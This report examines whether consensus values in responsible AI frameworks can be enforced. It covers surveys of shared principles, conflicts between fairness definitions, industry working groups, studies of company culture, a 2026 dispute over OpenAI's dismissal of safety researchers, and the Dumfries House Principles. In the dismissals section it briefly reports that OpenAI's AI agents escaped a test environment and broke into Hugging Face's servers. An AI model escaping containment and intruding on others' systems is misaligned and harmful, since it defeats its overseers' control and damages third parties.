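# Consensus values in responsible AI frameworks and whether they can be enforced

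## What consensus values are, and what it takes to enforce one

A responsible AI framework is a document in which a company, a government or a group of experts sets out values for artificial intelligence (AI) and describes, in varying detail, how an organisation should act on them. The terms transparency, fairness, accountability, privacy and safety recur across frameworks. A consensus value is one that everyone who takes part in the drafting agrees to endorse. Drafters usually reach consensus through a stakeholder process, in which companies, officials, experts or affected people comment on a shared text or negotiate it.

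In "responsible AI", the word "responsible" applies to people, not software. The *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2025) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, rejects the idea that an AI system could carry responsibility and so relieve governments and companies of theirs, and argues that those who shape the tools should answer for them.

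Nearly all of these frameworks are soft law, meaning they aim to guide conduct but no court or regulator can enforce them directly. A signatory who ignores one breaks no law. People disagree about whether this makes the agreement worthless, and part of the dispute is over how much agreement there is.

### Counting the agreement

In 2018, researchers began to count the principles that AI ethics documents share. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) lists the early attempts, including one by Floridi and colleagues, who condensed the 47 principles in six documents into five: beneficence, non-maleficence (the duty not to do harm), autonomy, justice and explicability. The first four come from medical ethics.

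A year later, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, made a larger count, covering 84 documents. No database of such texts existed, so they checked four web pages that listed them and the results of six Google searches, then followed references until they found nothing new. One researcher tagged every relevant passage, and two sorted the tags into eleven values. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence and responsibility in 60 each, privacy in 47, trust in 28, and solidarity in only 6. No value appeared in all 84. Companies issued 19 of the documents and government agencies 18. Twenty came from the United States, 14 from the United Kingdom, and none from any individual African or South American country.

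*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020), from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, grouped 47 principles from 36 documents under eight themes. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in every document, privacy and accountability in 97% and transparency in 94%. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, thought such samples were too small to show a worldwide consensus. Starting from two public inventories, they gathered 200 documents from 37 countries in five languages. Team members each coded a share, and one person then reviewed the whole set for consistency. Transparency, fairness, privacy and accountability again ranked near the top of the 17 groups of principles, together with reliability and safety, which 78% of the documents mentioned. The geographic spread barely changed in the larger sample, with 58 documents from the United States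 and one from all of Africa, which the team attributed partly to the languages and search methods it used.

These studies describe an earlier period. Of the 200 documents, 129 date from 2017 to 2019. A newer mapping, *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026), covers 13 texts that international bodies issued between 2018 and 2025. A legal researcher coded six of them by hand, the team ran topic-modelling software over all 13, and the two methods together yielded 157 distinct concepts. Some of the hand-coded concepts occurred in at least five of the six texts. This overlap is weaker evidence of consensus than it seems, because the G20 text among the six follows the OECD's principles, so the two are not independent.

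Their comparison of legal force is more useful. All 38 OECD members and eight other countries support the OECD's Recommendation on AI, and 193 countries have signed up to a recommendation from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Neither is legally binding, and both address governments rather than companies. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, but no signatory had ratified it as of March 2026. Of the frameworks compared, only the European Union's AI Act binds private companies directly.

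Part of the convergence also comes from how the studies grouped values. Jobin and colleagues filed diversity, accessibility, reversibility and redress under "justice and fairness", so a company that promised accessible products and a charity that demanded a right of appeal would both have counted toward the 68. Corrêa and colleagues grouped personal autonomy with "technological sovereignty", the self-sufficiency of states. Counting values across documents requires broad categories, but these can make documents that share a vocabulary appear to agree on policy.

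### One word, two rules

Jobin and colleagues found that drafters differed over what each value meant, why it mattered, whom it concerned and how to put it into practice. Some wanted to build public trust in AI, while one group warned against trusting it too much. Most of the documents that Corrêa and colleagues read made developers accountable, but a few extended accountability to users and even to algorithms. Interpretations of privacy can vary even more. Corrêa and colleagues cite a 2018 Chinese white paper whose drafters allowed for AI to gather more information than people had consented to give, and an Indian strategy paper whose drafters wanted the whole population to learn enough to consent properly.

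The trouble with fairness is arithmetical. Suppose a company uses software to decide which job applicants to interview. It receives 100 applications each from groups A and B, with 60 qualified applicants in group A and 30 in group B. The software makes errors at the same rates for both groups, selecting 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones. The company therefore invites 52 people from group A (48 qualified and 4 unqualified) and 31 from group B (24 qualified and 7 unqualified).

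This is fair under the definition researchers call equalised odds, because a qualified applicant has an 80% chance of an interview and an unqualified one a 10% chance, whichever group they belong to. It is unfair under demographic parity, which requires the same share of each group to get an interview, because 52% of group A get one and only 31% of group B. The company could close the gap by inviting 21 more people from group B, but only 6 qualified applicants are left in that group, so at least 15 of the 21 would be unqualified. If the company invites all 6, the process meets demographic parity but no longer meets equalised odds. Qualified applicants from group B are then certain of an interview, while those from group A still have an 80% chance. Unqualified applicants have a 31% chance in group B and a 10% chance in group A.

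Better software does not remove the conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the chance that a qualified applicant gets an interview, and *f* the chance for an unqualified one. The share of the group that the company invites is then *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, as equalised odds requires, the difference between the two invited shares is

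(*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>)(*t* − *f*),

which in the example is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 percentage points. It comes to zero only if the groups contain equal shares of qualified people, or if *t* equals *f*, in which case the software does no better than a lottery.

People who think that interviews should go to the qualified will prefer equalised odds, but those who doubt the label "qualified" have a reason to look at the shares instead, and the doubt is often justified. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) imagined a company that counts employees as good if they are rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work, that label puts them at a disadvantage even where they outperform their colleagues in everything else. Software could satisfy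 equalised odds perfectly with respect to this label and still disadvantage them. A third company might take fairness to mean what discrimination law requires, but Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that most such laws cover only protected characteristics such as skin colour, and an AI system can sort people into new classes that match none of them.

All of these companies could sign the same pledge to be fair, adopt rules that contradict each other, and keep their word.

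### Mittelstadt's objection and the reply to it

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) starts from the problem that words such as "fairness" and "dignity" are what philosophers call essentially contested concepts. People can interpret them in conflicting ways, rationally and in good faith, and the conflict only surfaces when someone has to apply the word. Medicine has used principles of this kind for decades and has made them work tolerably well. Mittelstadt argued that this was possible because medicine has four things that AI development lacks.

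One condition for enforcing a consensus value is a common aim. Doctors work for the health of their patients and have a fiduciary duty to them, which is a legal duty to put their interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and companies and their employees owe their main duty to shareholders. Public and private interests therefore compete in AI development, whereas balancing them in medicine is fundamentally cooperative.

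Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association wrote its first code in 1847, and the profession has revised its standards after its worst failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for example, followed the experiments on human beings in Nazi Germany. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no such shared history. The codes of their two largest professional associations, the IEEE and the ACM, are shorter and more theoretical than medicine's.

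The third contrast is in how principles are put into practice. Medicine does this through ethics committees, licensing boards and the review of difficult cases. AI has design methods that bring values into development, but researchers have tried them mostly in universities, without the pressure to release a product quickly. Mittelstadt added that consensus on a principle does not justify the specific rules later derived from it. Each step of the translation needs its own justification.

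The last requirement is accountability. A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice and lose the licence to practise. A software engineer who breaks the ACM's code can be expelled from the ACM but, in most countries, can keep working.

Mittelstadt's evidence concerns codes of conduct. He cited an experiment in which the ACM's code had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students, and a meta-analysis in which the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. An effect appeared only where organisations enforced the code and built it into their culture. The meta-analysis covered workplaces in general, so applying its results to AI companies is a plausible inference. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) repeats the conclusion that there is little evidence of frameworks changing how anyone designs AI, but its source is Mittelstadt's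 2019 article, so it adds no independent evidence.

The best reply accepts that principles alone guarantee nothing, but holds that they never had to work alone. On this view, once governments, companies and professions agree that transparency matters, legislators know what to legislate about, standards bodies know what to standardise, and professional associations know what to teach. The comparison with medicine lends some support, since the Nuremberg Code began as a short list of principles. So do events in Europe, where an expert group of the European Commission published ethics guidelines in 2019 and the Commission proposed the AI Act two years later. Corrêa and colleagues noted that the number of AI bills in legislative records rose from one in 2016 to 18 in 2021, and thought that principles might be on their way to becoming law. Mittelstadt conceded that the approach could be called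 a success if a binding framework with clear duties towards users did emerge from AI ethics.

The fact that laws came after principles does not prove that the principles led to them. Of the 200 documents in *Worldwide AI ethics*, 98% contained non-binding guidance and 4.5% proposed binding rules (a document could do both). Even among the documents that governments wrote, only 18.7% proposed binding rules. Mittelstadt warned of the opposite effect, in which companies' public pledges give policymakers a reason not to legislate. Principles could encourage laws in some countries or periods and discourage them in others. Even where they do lead to laws, a legislator who turns "fairness" into a rule for hiring software still has to choose between equal odds and equal shares, because agreement on the word does not settle which one is required.

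### Five questions to ask of a value

*The Concept of Legalization* (2000), by Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and colleagues, proposes three measures for placing a norm among the many stages between a pledge and a statute. The measures were designed for international agreements, which range from vague declarations to treaties with courts attached, but they suit companies just as well. Each is a matter of degree, and a norm can score high on one and low on another.

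1. **Obligation.** Does the norm bind those it addresses, or only encourage them?
2. **Precision.** How exactly does the text define the conduct it requires?
3. **Delegation.** May a third party, such as a court or a regulator, interpret the norm and apply it?

With AI two more questions are necessary, because most of the conduct takes place inside companies, where outsiders cannot watch.

4. **Evidence.** What can an outsider see that would show whether an organisation kept to the norm?
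5. **Consequence.** What follows a breach?

The questions apply equally well to a law with fines and to a set of principles without legal force, such as the Dumfries House Principles of 2026.

A first-party assessment, or self-assessment, is an organisation's check of its own conduct against a list. A third-party assessment is a check by a body independent of both the organisation and its customers. Certification is a third party's written statement that a product, process or organisation meets a stated standard. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certification body is competent and impartial.

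An assessor can examine how an organisation is managed or what it produces. A management system standard covers how an organisation sets policies, assigns duties and reviews itself, so a company can meet one without anyone testing whether its hiring software is fair. Conformity assessment is how a provider shows that a product meets legal requirements. Consequences can include benefits as well as punishments. A safe harbour, for example, is a legal rule that protects a company from some or all liability if it followed a named standard.

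Transparency, the most frequent value in the 2019 count, shows how the five questions work together. If a bank that scores loan applications with AI announces only that it is committed to transparency, readers learn almost nothing about what it will do. Jobin and colleagues found that drafters asked companies to disclose, among other things, their use of AI, the source code, the data, the system's limitations, the people responsible and the money invested. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly proposed audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. Corrêa and colleagues compare two definitions. The Chinese company Tencent's definition includes audits, information about a system's purpose and limits, and explanations of decisions "when appropriate". The consultancy PwC's definition requires that people be able to inspect the underlying models, explore the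 training data and get prompt explanations suited to their role. The bank could satisfy Tencent's definition without giving any outsider access to its training data.

Suppose the bank makes a precise promise to tell every applicant it rejects, in writing and within 14 days, that software scored the application and which three factors lowered the score most. Anyone can tell what would break this promise, but the bank can still withdraw it next month. It becomes binding when a legislature writes it into a statute or the bank writes it into its contracts.

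Disputes will immediately arise over what counts as a factor, such as whether "overall credit profile" names one or avoids naming one. Someone other than the bank has to decide, and if the statute gives a regulator that power, there is delegation. An applicant can see one letter, but can't tell how many other people never received theirs, or whether the three factors in the letter really drove the score. So the statute must also require the bank to keep a record of refusals and scores, and to open it to the regulator or an independent auditor. Finally, violations must have consequences, such as a fine for each missing letter or a right for the applicant to claim damages, because otherwise a bank that finds the letters expensive will stop sending them.

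A court can enforce the duty that results from this process, but that duty is much narrower than the slogan of transparency. It does not require anyone to publish source code, and it does not help an applicant who got the loan at a higher interest rate because of the same score. Some people who gladly endorsed transparency will oppose the letter, the record and the fine.

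## A British industry working group, and what studies of companies found about culture

In January 2020 Digital Catapult, a British organisation that helps industry adopt digital technology, convened a working group of UK companies that use AI but whose main business is something else. Digital Catapult's *Challenges to Responsible AI Adoption in Industry* (2021) acknowledges six members by name, who came from the chip designer Arm, the BBC, the Guardian, the mental health company Koa Health, Rolls-Royce, and the defence and electronics company Thales.

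The organisers excluded "AI-first" companies, which build models mainly for their own use and so control the data, the model and its maintenance. Most of the large ones are on the American West Coast, and Digital Catapult thought they already dominated the discussion of responsible AI. A newspaper that buys a recommendation system from a supplier has much less control over it and has different concerns.

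### Three workshops in 2020

At the first workshop, the members compared obstacles. They wanted somewhere safe to share what had worked and what hadn't, and evidence that responsible practice pays. They had trouble finding usable tools. Conflicting rules in different countries and vague requirements for auditing algorithms frustrated them, though one participant was wary of standards too. They also struggled to work out where the responsibility of a designer, an integrator or a supplier ends when a company buys an AI system. They discussed adding questions about ethics to the purchasing process as a quick remedy.

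The second workshop discussed this problem of buying and selling. Stephen Pattison of Arm presented an idea called the AI Supply Chain of Assurances, in which each company that contributes to a system gives the next one a specific assurance about its own part. A data owner might confirm that it has people's consent for the proposed use, and a company that processes the data might confirm that it trained and supported the workers who labelled it. Together, the assurances would let users, auditors and regulators see who is responsible for what.

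At the third workshop, the members tried the idea out. They identified 16 roles in AI supply chains, marked the ones their own companies played, and drew links wherever one role might need an assurance from another. They then took seven principles that the European Commission's expert group had published in 2019, rather than negotiating their own, and completed sentences of the form "As a [role] I want to [...] so that [principle is assured]". A member might have written that, as a buyer of data, they want to see the consent forms so that privacy is assured.

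The members had no recorded dispute over the values, perhaps because they borrowed them. In Digital Catapult's record, they agreed most firmly that companies would achieve more together than alone. They knew that many similar groups existed and thought that theirs had to do more than talk.

The working group valued trust mainly as a condition of adoption. It expected consumers to use more AI if companies could show that it was trustworthy, and businesses to buy with more confidence if suppliers gave assurances. Digital Catapult wrote almost nothing about organisational culture, meaning the shared habits and expectations that determine how people act when no rule settles what to do. It came closest when it remarked that employees have moral reasons to avoid harm even where the law is unclear, and that this makes them cautious. It counted this caution as a barrier to adoption, but a responsible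 company may need engineers who hesitate to answer for a system that nobody fully understands.

Digital Catapult admitted that the chain of assurances was still "ill-defined" and proposed to develop it through practice. It asked companies for case studies over the following year and planned its own project, KnowRisk, to test the idea in cases where several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data.

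The working group modelled its proposal on the Kimberley Process, the international scheme against trade in conflict diamonds. Governments issue certificates, and participating countries trade rough diamonds only with one another, so a seller without a certificate can't sell to them. The working group's proposal had no equivalent. An assurance about consent can be precise, and two companies can make it binding by writing it into their contract, but the members didn't name anyone to check it or any penalty for a false one.

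The group had no representatives of regulators or of the people about whom AI systems make predictions or decisions. Digital Catapult acknowledged both gaps and wrote that a working chain would need both groups' collaboration. Their absence limits the proposal, because assurances pass from supplier to buyer, and a job applicant rejected by the finished system is neither. If someone showed her the chain, she could learn who was responsible, but it would give her no claim against anyone in it.

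### Business in the Community's framework of 2026

A later British framework, *Responsible Business in an AI World* (2026), has much more about culture. It comes from Business in the Community, a membership organisation that promotes responsible business. In 2025 the organisation held five "Responsible AI Labs", on responsible business, cybersecurity, the workplace, the environment and society. Participants read a briefing that academics had helped to write, discussed it in groups, and later commented on a draft. The framework credits five member companies (Verizon Business, Deloitte, Grant Thornton and the law firms Pinsent Masons and Shoosmiths), seven academic experts and five other organisations, including two cancer charities. Its introduction mentions government among the partners, but the list of contributors includes no government body.

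The framework has a core section on ethics, governance and strategy, and further sections on skills, diversity, wellbeing and the environment. Each sorts its advice into four levels of maturity. The core section includes these actions:

| Level | Examples of what a company should do |
|---|---|
| Adopting | List all AI tools in use, including those that staff use without approval; start a register of risks |
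| Embedding | Set up a governance committee under a senior leader; promote "a culture of responsible AI" through training and clear reporting channels |
| Leading | Publish responsible AI principles; define which actions an AI agent may take without human approval |
| Transforming | Create a "College of Experts" to scrutinise the company's use of AI; campaign for transparency standards across the industry |

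A company decides for itself which level it has reached. Business in the Community expects it to take the steps towards the next one, but sets no deadline and provides for no outside check. Members also use its related Health Check to measure their own progress. Some actions involve outsiders, such as hiring certifiers to test for bias or working with charities on environmental audits, but these appear only from the "leading" level upwards, which careless companies may never reach.

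The case studies have a similar weakness. Deloitte helped to shape the framework and wrote one of its forewords. It also appears as an example of the highest level, although, according to a note, public information mostly describes its advice to clients. The account of Unilever's AI governance relies on a page by Holistic AI, which sold Unilever the service and had a co-founder among the academic experts. Two of the five subjects have no example at the highest level, and companies that think they qualify are invited to get in touch.

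One of the failures was at Boeing, which installed motion sensors in its offices in 2024 to track whether employees were present. Staff objected that the sensors were intrusive and that the company had not been open about them, and Boeing quickly dropped the plan. Employees enforced the standard of privacy they expected without an auditor or regulator, which is roughly what advocates of a responsible culture hope for.

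### Awareness has grown faster than support

Mittelstadt's evidence on codes of conduct came from workplaces in general, but there is now considerable research on AI companies themselves. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies published between 2019 and August 2025, each of which had to involve people who work on AI in industry. Deng, Balayn and colleagues started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new.

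Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 of the studies with an average of 27 participants. Surveys were used in 28 studies and workshops in 26. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, which involves observing people at work, and only two ran controlled experiments. The review can therefore show what practitioners report about their companies, but little about what would happen if a company's culture changed. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written papers that qualified for inclusion.

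The findings have become more encouraging over time. Up to 2022, many developers told researchers that fairness or explainability had nothing to do with their work. Some had discovered biases in their systems by accident. Studies since 2023 describe regular fairness tests, specialised jobs and, in some companies, documentation that counts towards an employee's performance targets. One researcher interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, when they reported a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

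Support from employers has not kept up. More than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners described severely understaffed teams, evaluations squeezed into a product team's schedule, and leaders who resisted whenever the work would cost money or delay a launch. Some practitioners burned out, and others chose different work. If culture is what people do when no rule settles the matter, the culture at many of these companies favored shipping the product.

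A lack of knowledge makes this worse. In a 2023 study that Deng and colleagues cite, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to argue that their model was fair. The hiring software in the earlier example passes one test of fairness and fails another, so a developer with this habit could find a favourable result without anyone in the company being dishonest.

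The review also suggests that regulation and customer demand can change companies' priorities. Practitioners often won over their managers by pointing to regulation, sometimes before it had taken effect. Customers who asked for explainable systems had a similar influence. Practitioners ranked privacy first in all four surveys that compared values, and privacy has the most established body of law behind it. European practitioners frequently traced their awareness to the EU's data protection law. These findings are more consistent with law creating culture than with culture making law unnecessary, though they don't prove that law has this effect.

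National culture also matters. One study linked German practitioners' concern for equity and privacy to their country's tradition of works councils, which give employees a say in how a company is run. Several studies of Asian practitioners found more enthusiasm for technical progress and less interest in responsible AI, but only nine of the 161 papers included participants from Asia, so the comparison is weak.

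### Whose concerns reach the developers

Digital Catapult's working group met without the people AI systems affect, and most companies develop AI without them too. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared what official guidance recommends with what companies do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, excluding documents by companies. Most of the organisations recommended consultation to give affected communities more power over the design of AI and to help developers understand the setting in which a system will operate; each reason appeared in guidance from 26 of the 29.

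The team then surveyed 130 practitioners and interviewed ten of them. Most survey questions were about one system the participant had worked on, so that people would describe what they had done rather than what they thought best.

Practitioners' motives were largely commercial. When they consulted people inside or outside the company, 58% did so to understand those people's needs and 48% to make the product easier to use, while 11% wanted to give some control to the people the system affected. Only 4% had involved the general public, although 28% said their system affected it. Similarly, 11% had involved affected people who were not users, although 32% said their system affected such people. Practitioners who expected their system to affect one of these groups were not significantly more likely to involve it.

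Consultation also tended to come late. The most common methods were prototype and usability tests, which take place after a company has decided what the system is for. None of the ten interviewees had worked with users or other affected people to set a system's objectives. Eight said the results of consultation could conflict with their employer's commercial interests. One had found serious risks to a vulnerable group and reported them to management, whose only concern was the company's reputation. In this interviewee's words, "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit".

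The sample has flaws. Most participants came from an online platform that could not select AI practitioners directly, so the researchers relied on screening questions. The interviewees had volunteered for a further conversation and were probably more sympathetic to consultation than their colleagues, so ordinary practice may be worse than they described. Several wished their managers cared more about the people affected. This is a problem for any theory that relies on culture alone, because these employees already held the right values but lacked the authority to act on them.

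### Which duties a team makes its own

Even where management supports the work, a team does not embrace every requirement equally. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, April 2026) studied a start-up that makes AI tools for training and supporting industrial workers and employs about ten people in development and related roles. Jarvers was the company's own AI governance officer, which gave the researchers unusual access but also meant that he was studying his colleagues' response to his own project. An outside facilitator helped run the session and took independent notes.

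In November 2025 eight employees (three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner) spent 90 minutes on 14 requirements that the researchers had drawn from the EU's AI Act. Most of this was voluntary preparation, because the company's products were not in the Act's high-risk category. The participants worked in three groups, noting what they already did about each requirement and proposing ways to meet it. The whole group then charted the proposals by impact and effort.

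Some requirements matched what the developers already wanted. When a customer reported an error, the developers needed a better record of what the AI had done, which would also satisfy the Act's logging rule. Other requirements described things the company already did and only had to write down, such as making clear to users that they were dealing with AI.

The developers had little enthusiasm for formal risk management and technical documentation. They rated the documentation's benefits beyond compliance as "negligible", and both requirements fell in the high-effort, low-impact part of the chart, which the researchers labelled the "Money Pit". Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos concluded that developers engage with a requirement when they see that it helps users or improves their own work, but treat it as box-ticking when it seems to benefit only auditors.

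The workshop changed some minds. One participant came to see governance as less of a "necessary evil", and the company turned the proposals into a 12-month plan. But seven of the eight participants still agreed afterwards that governance competes with product quality for time and resources, and the researchers could not say whether the new attitudes would last. The company's AI management system was certified under the ISO/IEC 42001 standard, but certification alone had not made developers aware of what the Act requires of a product.

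Eight people in one company cannot establish a general rule, but the result makes sense. Outsiders need documentation and formal risk records to check a company's conduct. If developers care about the product but resent the paperwork, a conscientious team can build a good system and leave little evidence that it did. Culture may therefore substitute fairly well for rules about quality but poorly for rules about evidence.

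Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and procedures that satisfy a regulator without changing what it does. They cite research which found that companies responded to American anti-discrimination law by creating personnel procedures, which courts accepted as signs of good faith even where treatment of employees had not improved. A company could use an AI ethics committee in the same way.

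### How an outsider could check a culture

Most advice on culture provides no way to check whether a company has followed it. AI Forum New Zealand's *Drive a Culture of Responsible Innovation* is typical. It recommends that leaders set an example, that companies reward people who raise concerns, and that staff have safe channels for doing so. Almost any company could claim to have met these sensible aims, and checking that claim requires someone to decide what evidence would count against it.

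Anonymous staff surveys are the cheapest tool, but employees know which answers their employer would like, and no survey is really anonymous in a company of ten people. A survey can also easily measure whether a policy exists rather than whether anyone follows it. One improvement, drawn from the method of Kallina and colleagues, is to ask about particular events. It is harder to give an empty answer to "On your last project, did anyone change or delay the release because of a fairness test?" than to "Does your company take fairness seriously?", which invites a polite yes. An independent body would have to run the survey and publish the results, including the bad ones.

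Naming an executive makes it clear whom to blame, provided the post carries some power. Among the practitioners Kallina and colleagues surveyed, 44% said that developers decided whom to consult and 35% that senior executives did, but only 14% mentioned someone responsible for ethics. An assessor could ask whether the executive can stop a release, how large their staff is, and when they last used their authority. Similarly, Deng and colleagues suggest that regulators require companies to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about the risks they found. Such records would let an assessor compare an executive's objections with what the company later released.

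Protected channels for raising concerns are the hardest of the three to judge from outside. If a channel receives no complaints, the company may have no problems, or its employees may be afraid to use it. Complaint figures are useful only alongside other information, such as how long the company took to respond and whether the people who complained still work there a year later.

Employees of AI companies have asked for such protection. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI, joined by one current and one former employee of Google DeepMind, called on AI companies to support "a culture of open criticism" and not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), about half of the signatories were anonymous, which suggests that they did not feel very safe. Legislatures can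 make such protection binding, as California has done for some employees of the largest AI developers in its law SB 53.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Deng and colleagues list the leading AI laboratories among the workplaces that researchers still need to study. Outsiders learn about the culture there largely from disputes, and one at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 shows how little outsiders can establish from them.

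On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had parted with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A spokesperson told reporters that an investigation had found they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Eight days later the company defended the decision in a public statement, citing a "breach of trust" and violations of "clear policies". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details of what the three had done.

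The researchers give a different account. In July OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI, to investigate, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told he was dismissed for the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety before its short-term corporate interests.

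In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three of the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had kept to "the working norms of the time". They said employees had been able to disagree openly and the company had encouraged them to draw on independent experts. They feared that former colleagues were now afraid to do either. They argued that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could lead to sudden dismissal, everyone at OpenAI would have to guess what was allowed. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that the three called the stated reasons for their dismissal pretexts, which OpenAI repeatedly denied.

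The two accounts conflict over motive but are compatible on much else. A company can have a written policy on confidential information while its staff, with their managers' knowledge, follow a looser custom that breaks it. OpenAI would then be right that a rule existed, and the researchers would be right that nobody had applied it in this way before. To check whether this happened, an investigator would need the policy, the messages to METR and evidence of how the company treated other employees who had shared similar material. OpenAI holds most of that evidence, and the letter went to bodies within the company.

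How the dismissals affected colleagues is a separate question from whether they were justified. A fair dismissal can frighten people if the employer explains it badly, and an unfair one may go unnoticed. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 employees signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which is some evidence that dissent at OpenAI had been fairly open. An independent, anonymous staff survey could help establish whether as many would sign one now, even if the reasons for the dismissals stay in dispute.

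## The Dumfries House Principles of 2026

In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, a stately home in Scotland and the headquarters of his charity, the King's Foundation. That meeting led to the Dumfries House Principles, ten statements about how people should develop and use AI. The King invited several of the large AI developers that Digital Catapult had kept out of its working group. A promise from these companies would matter to everyone who uses their models.

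### From Scotland to Buckingham Palace

The meeting took place on 17 September. Beforehand, a royal official said that the King would not give his own views but would "convene, engage, listen and encourage debate", according to The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit*. But he did urge his guests to keep the technology under human control, as Constantin reports in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

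The guests included Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia; Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind; and Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) also mentions the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and people from Anthropic. Civil society representatives also attended, according to the King's Foundation's account, *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026).

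The participants had to consider whether they could jointly champion a set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions on international affairs, then ran confidential talks through the autumn, where the text was developed. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) does not give the number of meetings or the names of the drafters.

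Ditchley published the Principles on 4 December, eleven weeks after the first meeting. The King marked the publication with a reception at Buckingham Palace, which the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, attended.

### The ten principles

Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the ten headings as published. In plainer words, they are:

1. Human progress depends on AI.
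2. Developers of the most advanced AI should be cautious.
3. AI must serve people and the environment.
4. Those who hold power over AI have responsibilities and should answer for how they use it.
5. Humans must remain accountable where the most is at stake.
6. The principles cover machines in the physical world as well as software.
7. Developers should design AI to be safe, honest and transparent.
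8. People should share the benefits and burdens of AI fairly.
9. AI can and should create more fulfilling and dignified work.
10. AI can and should improve education, especially for young and disadvantaged people.

Some of these principles are not rules. The first is an opinion, so nobody can break it, and the sixth only defines the scope of the others. Most of the vocabulary also appears in surveys of earlier documents, but none of the headings mentions privacy, which Fjeld and colleagues found in nearly all the documents they studied, though the third principle does name the environment alongside human beings. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) links the initiative to the King's long-standing concern for nature, so as host he may have influenced the text, but the confidential drafting makes this hard to confirm.

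The full document is five pages long and more specific in places. By Faisal's account, it reserves for humans any decision to kill, convict, or deny someone care or freedom. It also calls for protecting the entry-level jobs in which young people start their careers, and includes the use of energy, water and land among the burdens to be shared.

### The companies contributed but did not sign

Press reports disagree about what the companies did. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories and refers to a signing. The title of Gibson's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) suggests at least an endorsement.

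The Ditchley Foundation says only that guests at the reception, some of them from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, had "contributed to the development of the Principles". It doesn't mention any company signing or formally adopting them. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that the guidelines were "developed with" the companies, and Faisal, despite the word "agreed" in his title, writes that there is no list of signatories. The best reading is that people from these companies helped write the text but the companies themselves signed nothing.

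OpenAI came closest to endorsing the Principles. George Osborne, who runs its work with national governments, said in Ditchley's announcement that "we welcome" them. Welcoming them does not commit OpenAI to following them, and the announcement has no statement from the other five.

A company may not be committed to the principles even if its employees contributed to them. *Artificial intelligence and national security in 2025* (Ditchley Foundation, 2025) sets out the Ditchley Rule, under which Ditchley normally holds its discussions. Participants speak in a personal capacity, not for their institutions, and may later use the substance of what they heard but never reveal who said it. Ditchley has called the 2026 talks confidential but has not specified whether this rule applied. If it did, an Nvidia employee who argued for a sentence in the principles was not committing Nvidia to it.

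The Ditchley Foundation writes that the aim of the Principles "is not to prescribe a regulatory system". They offer values and limits "against which we might judge our choices". This would be self-assessment, because the people who make the choices would also judge them. The Principles create no legal duty by themselves, since no company signed them and no legislature passed them, though LaCasse thought it unclear whether they bind anyone.

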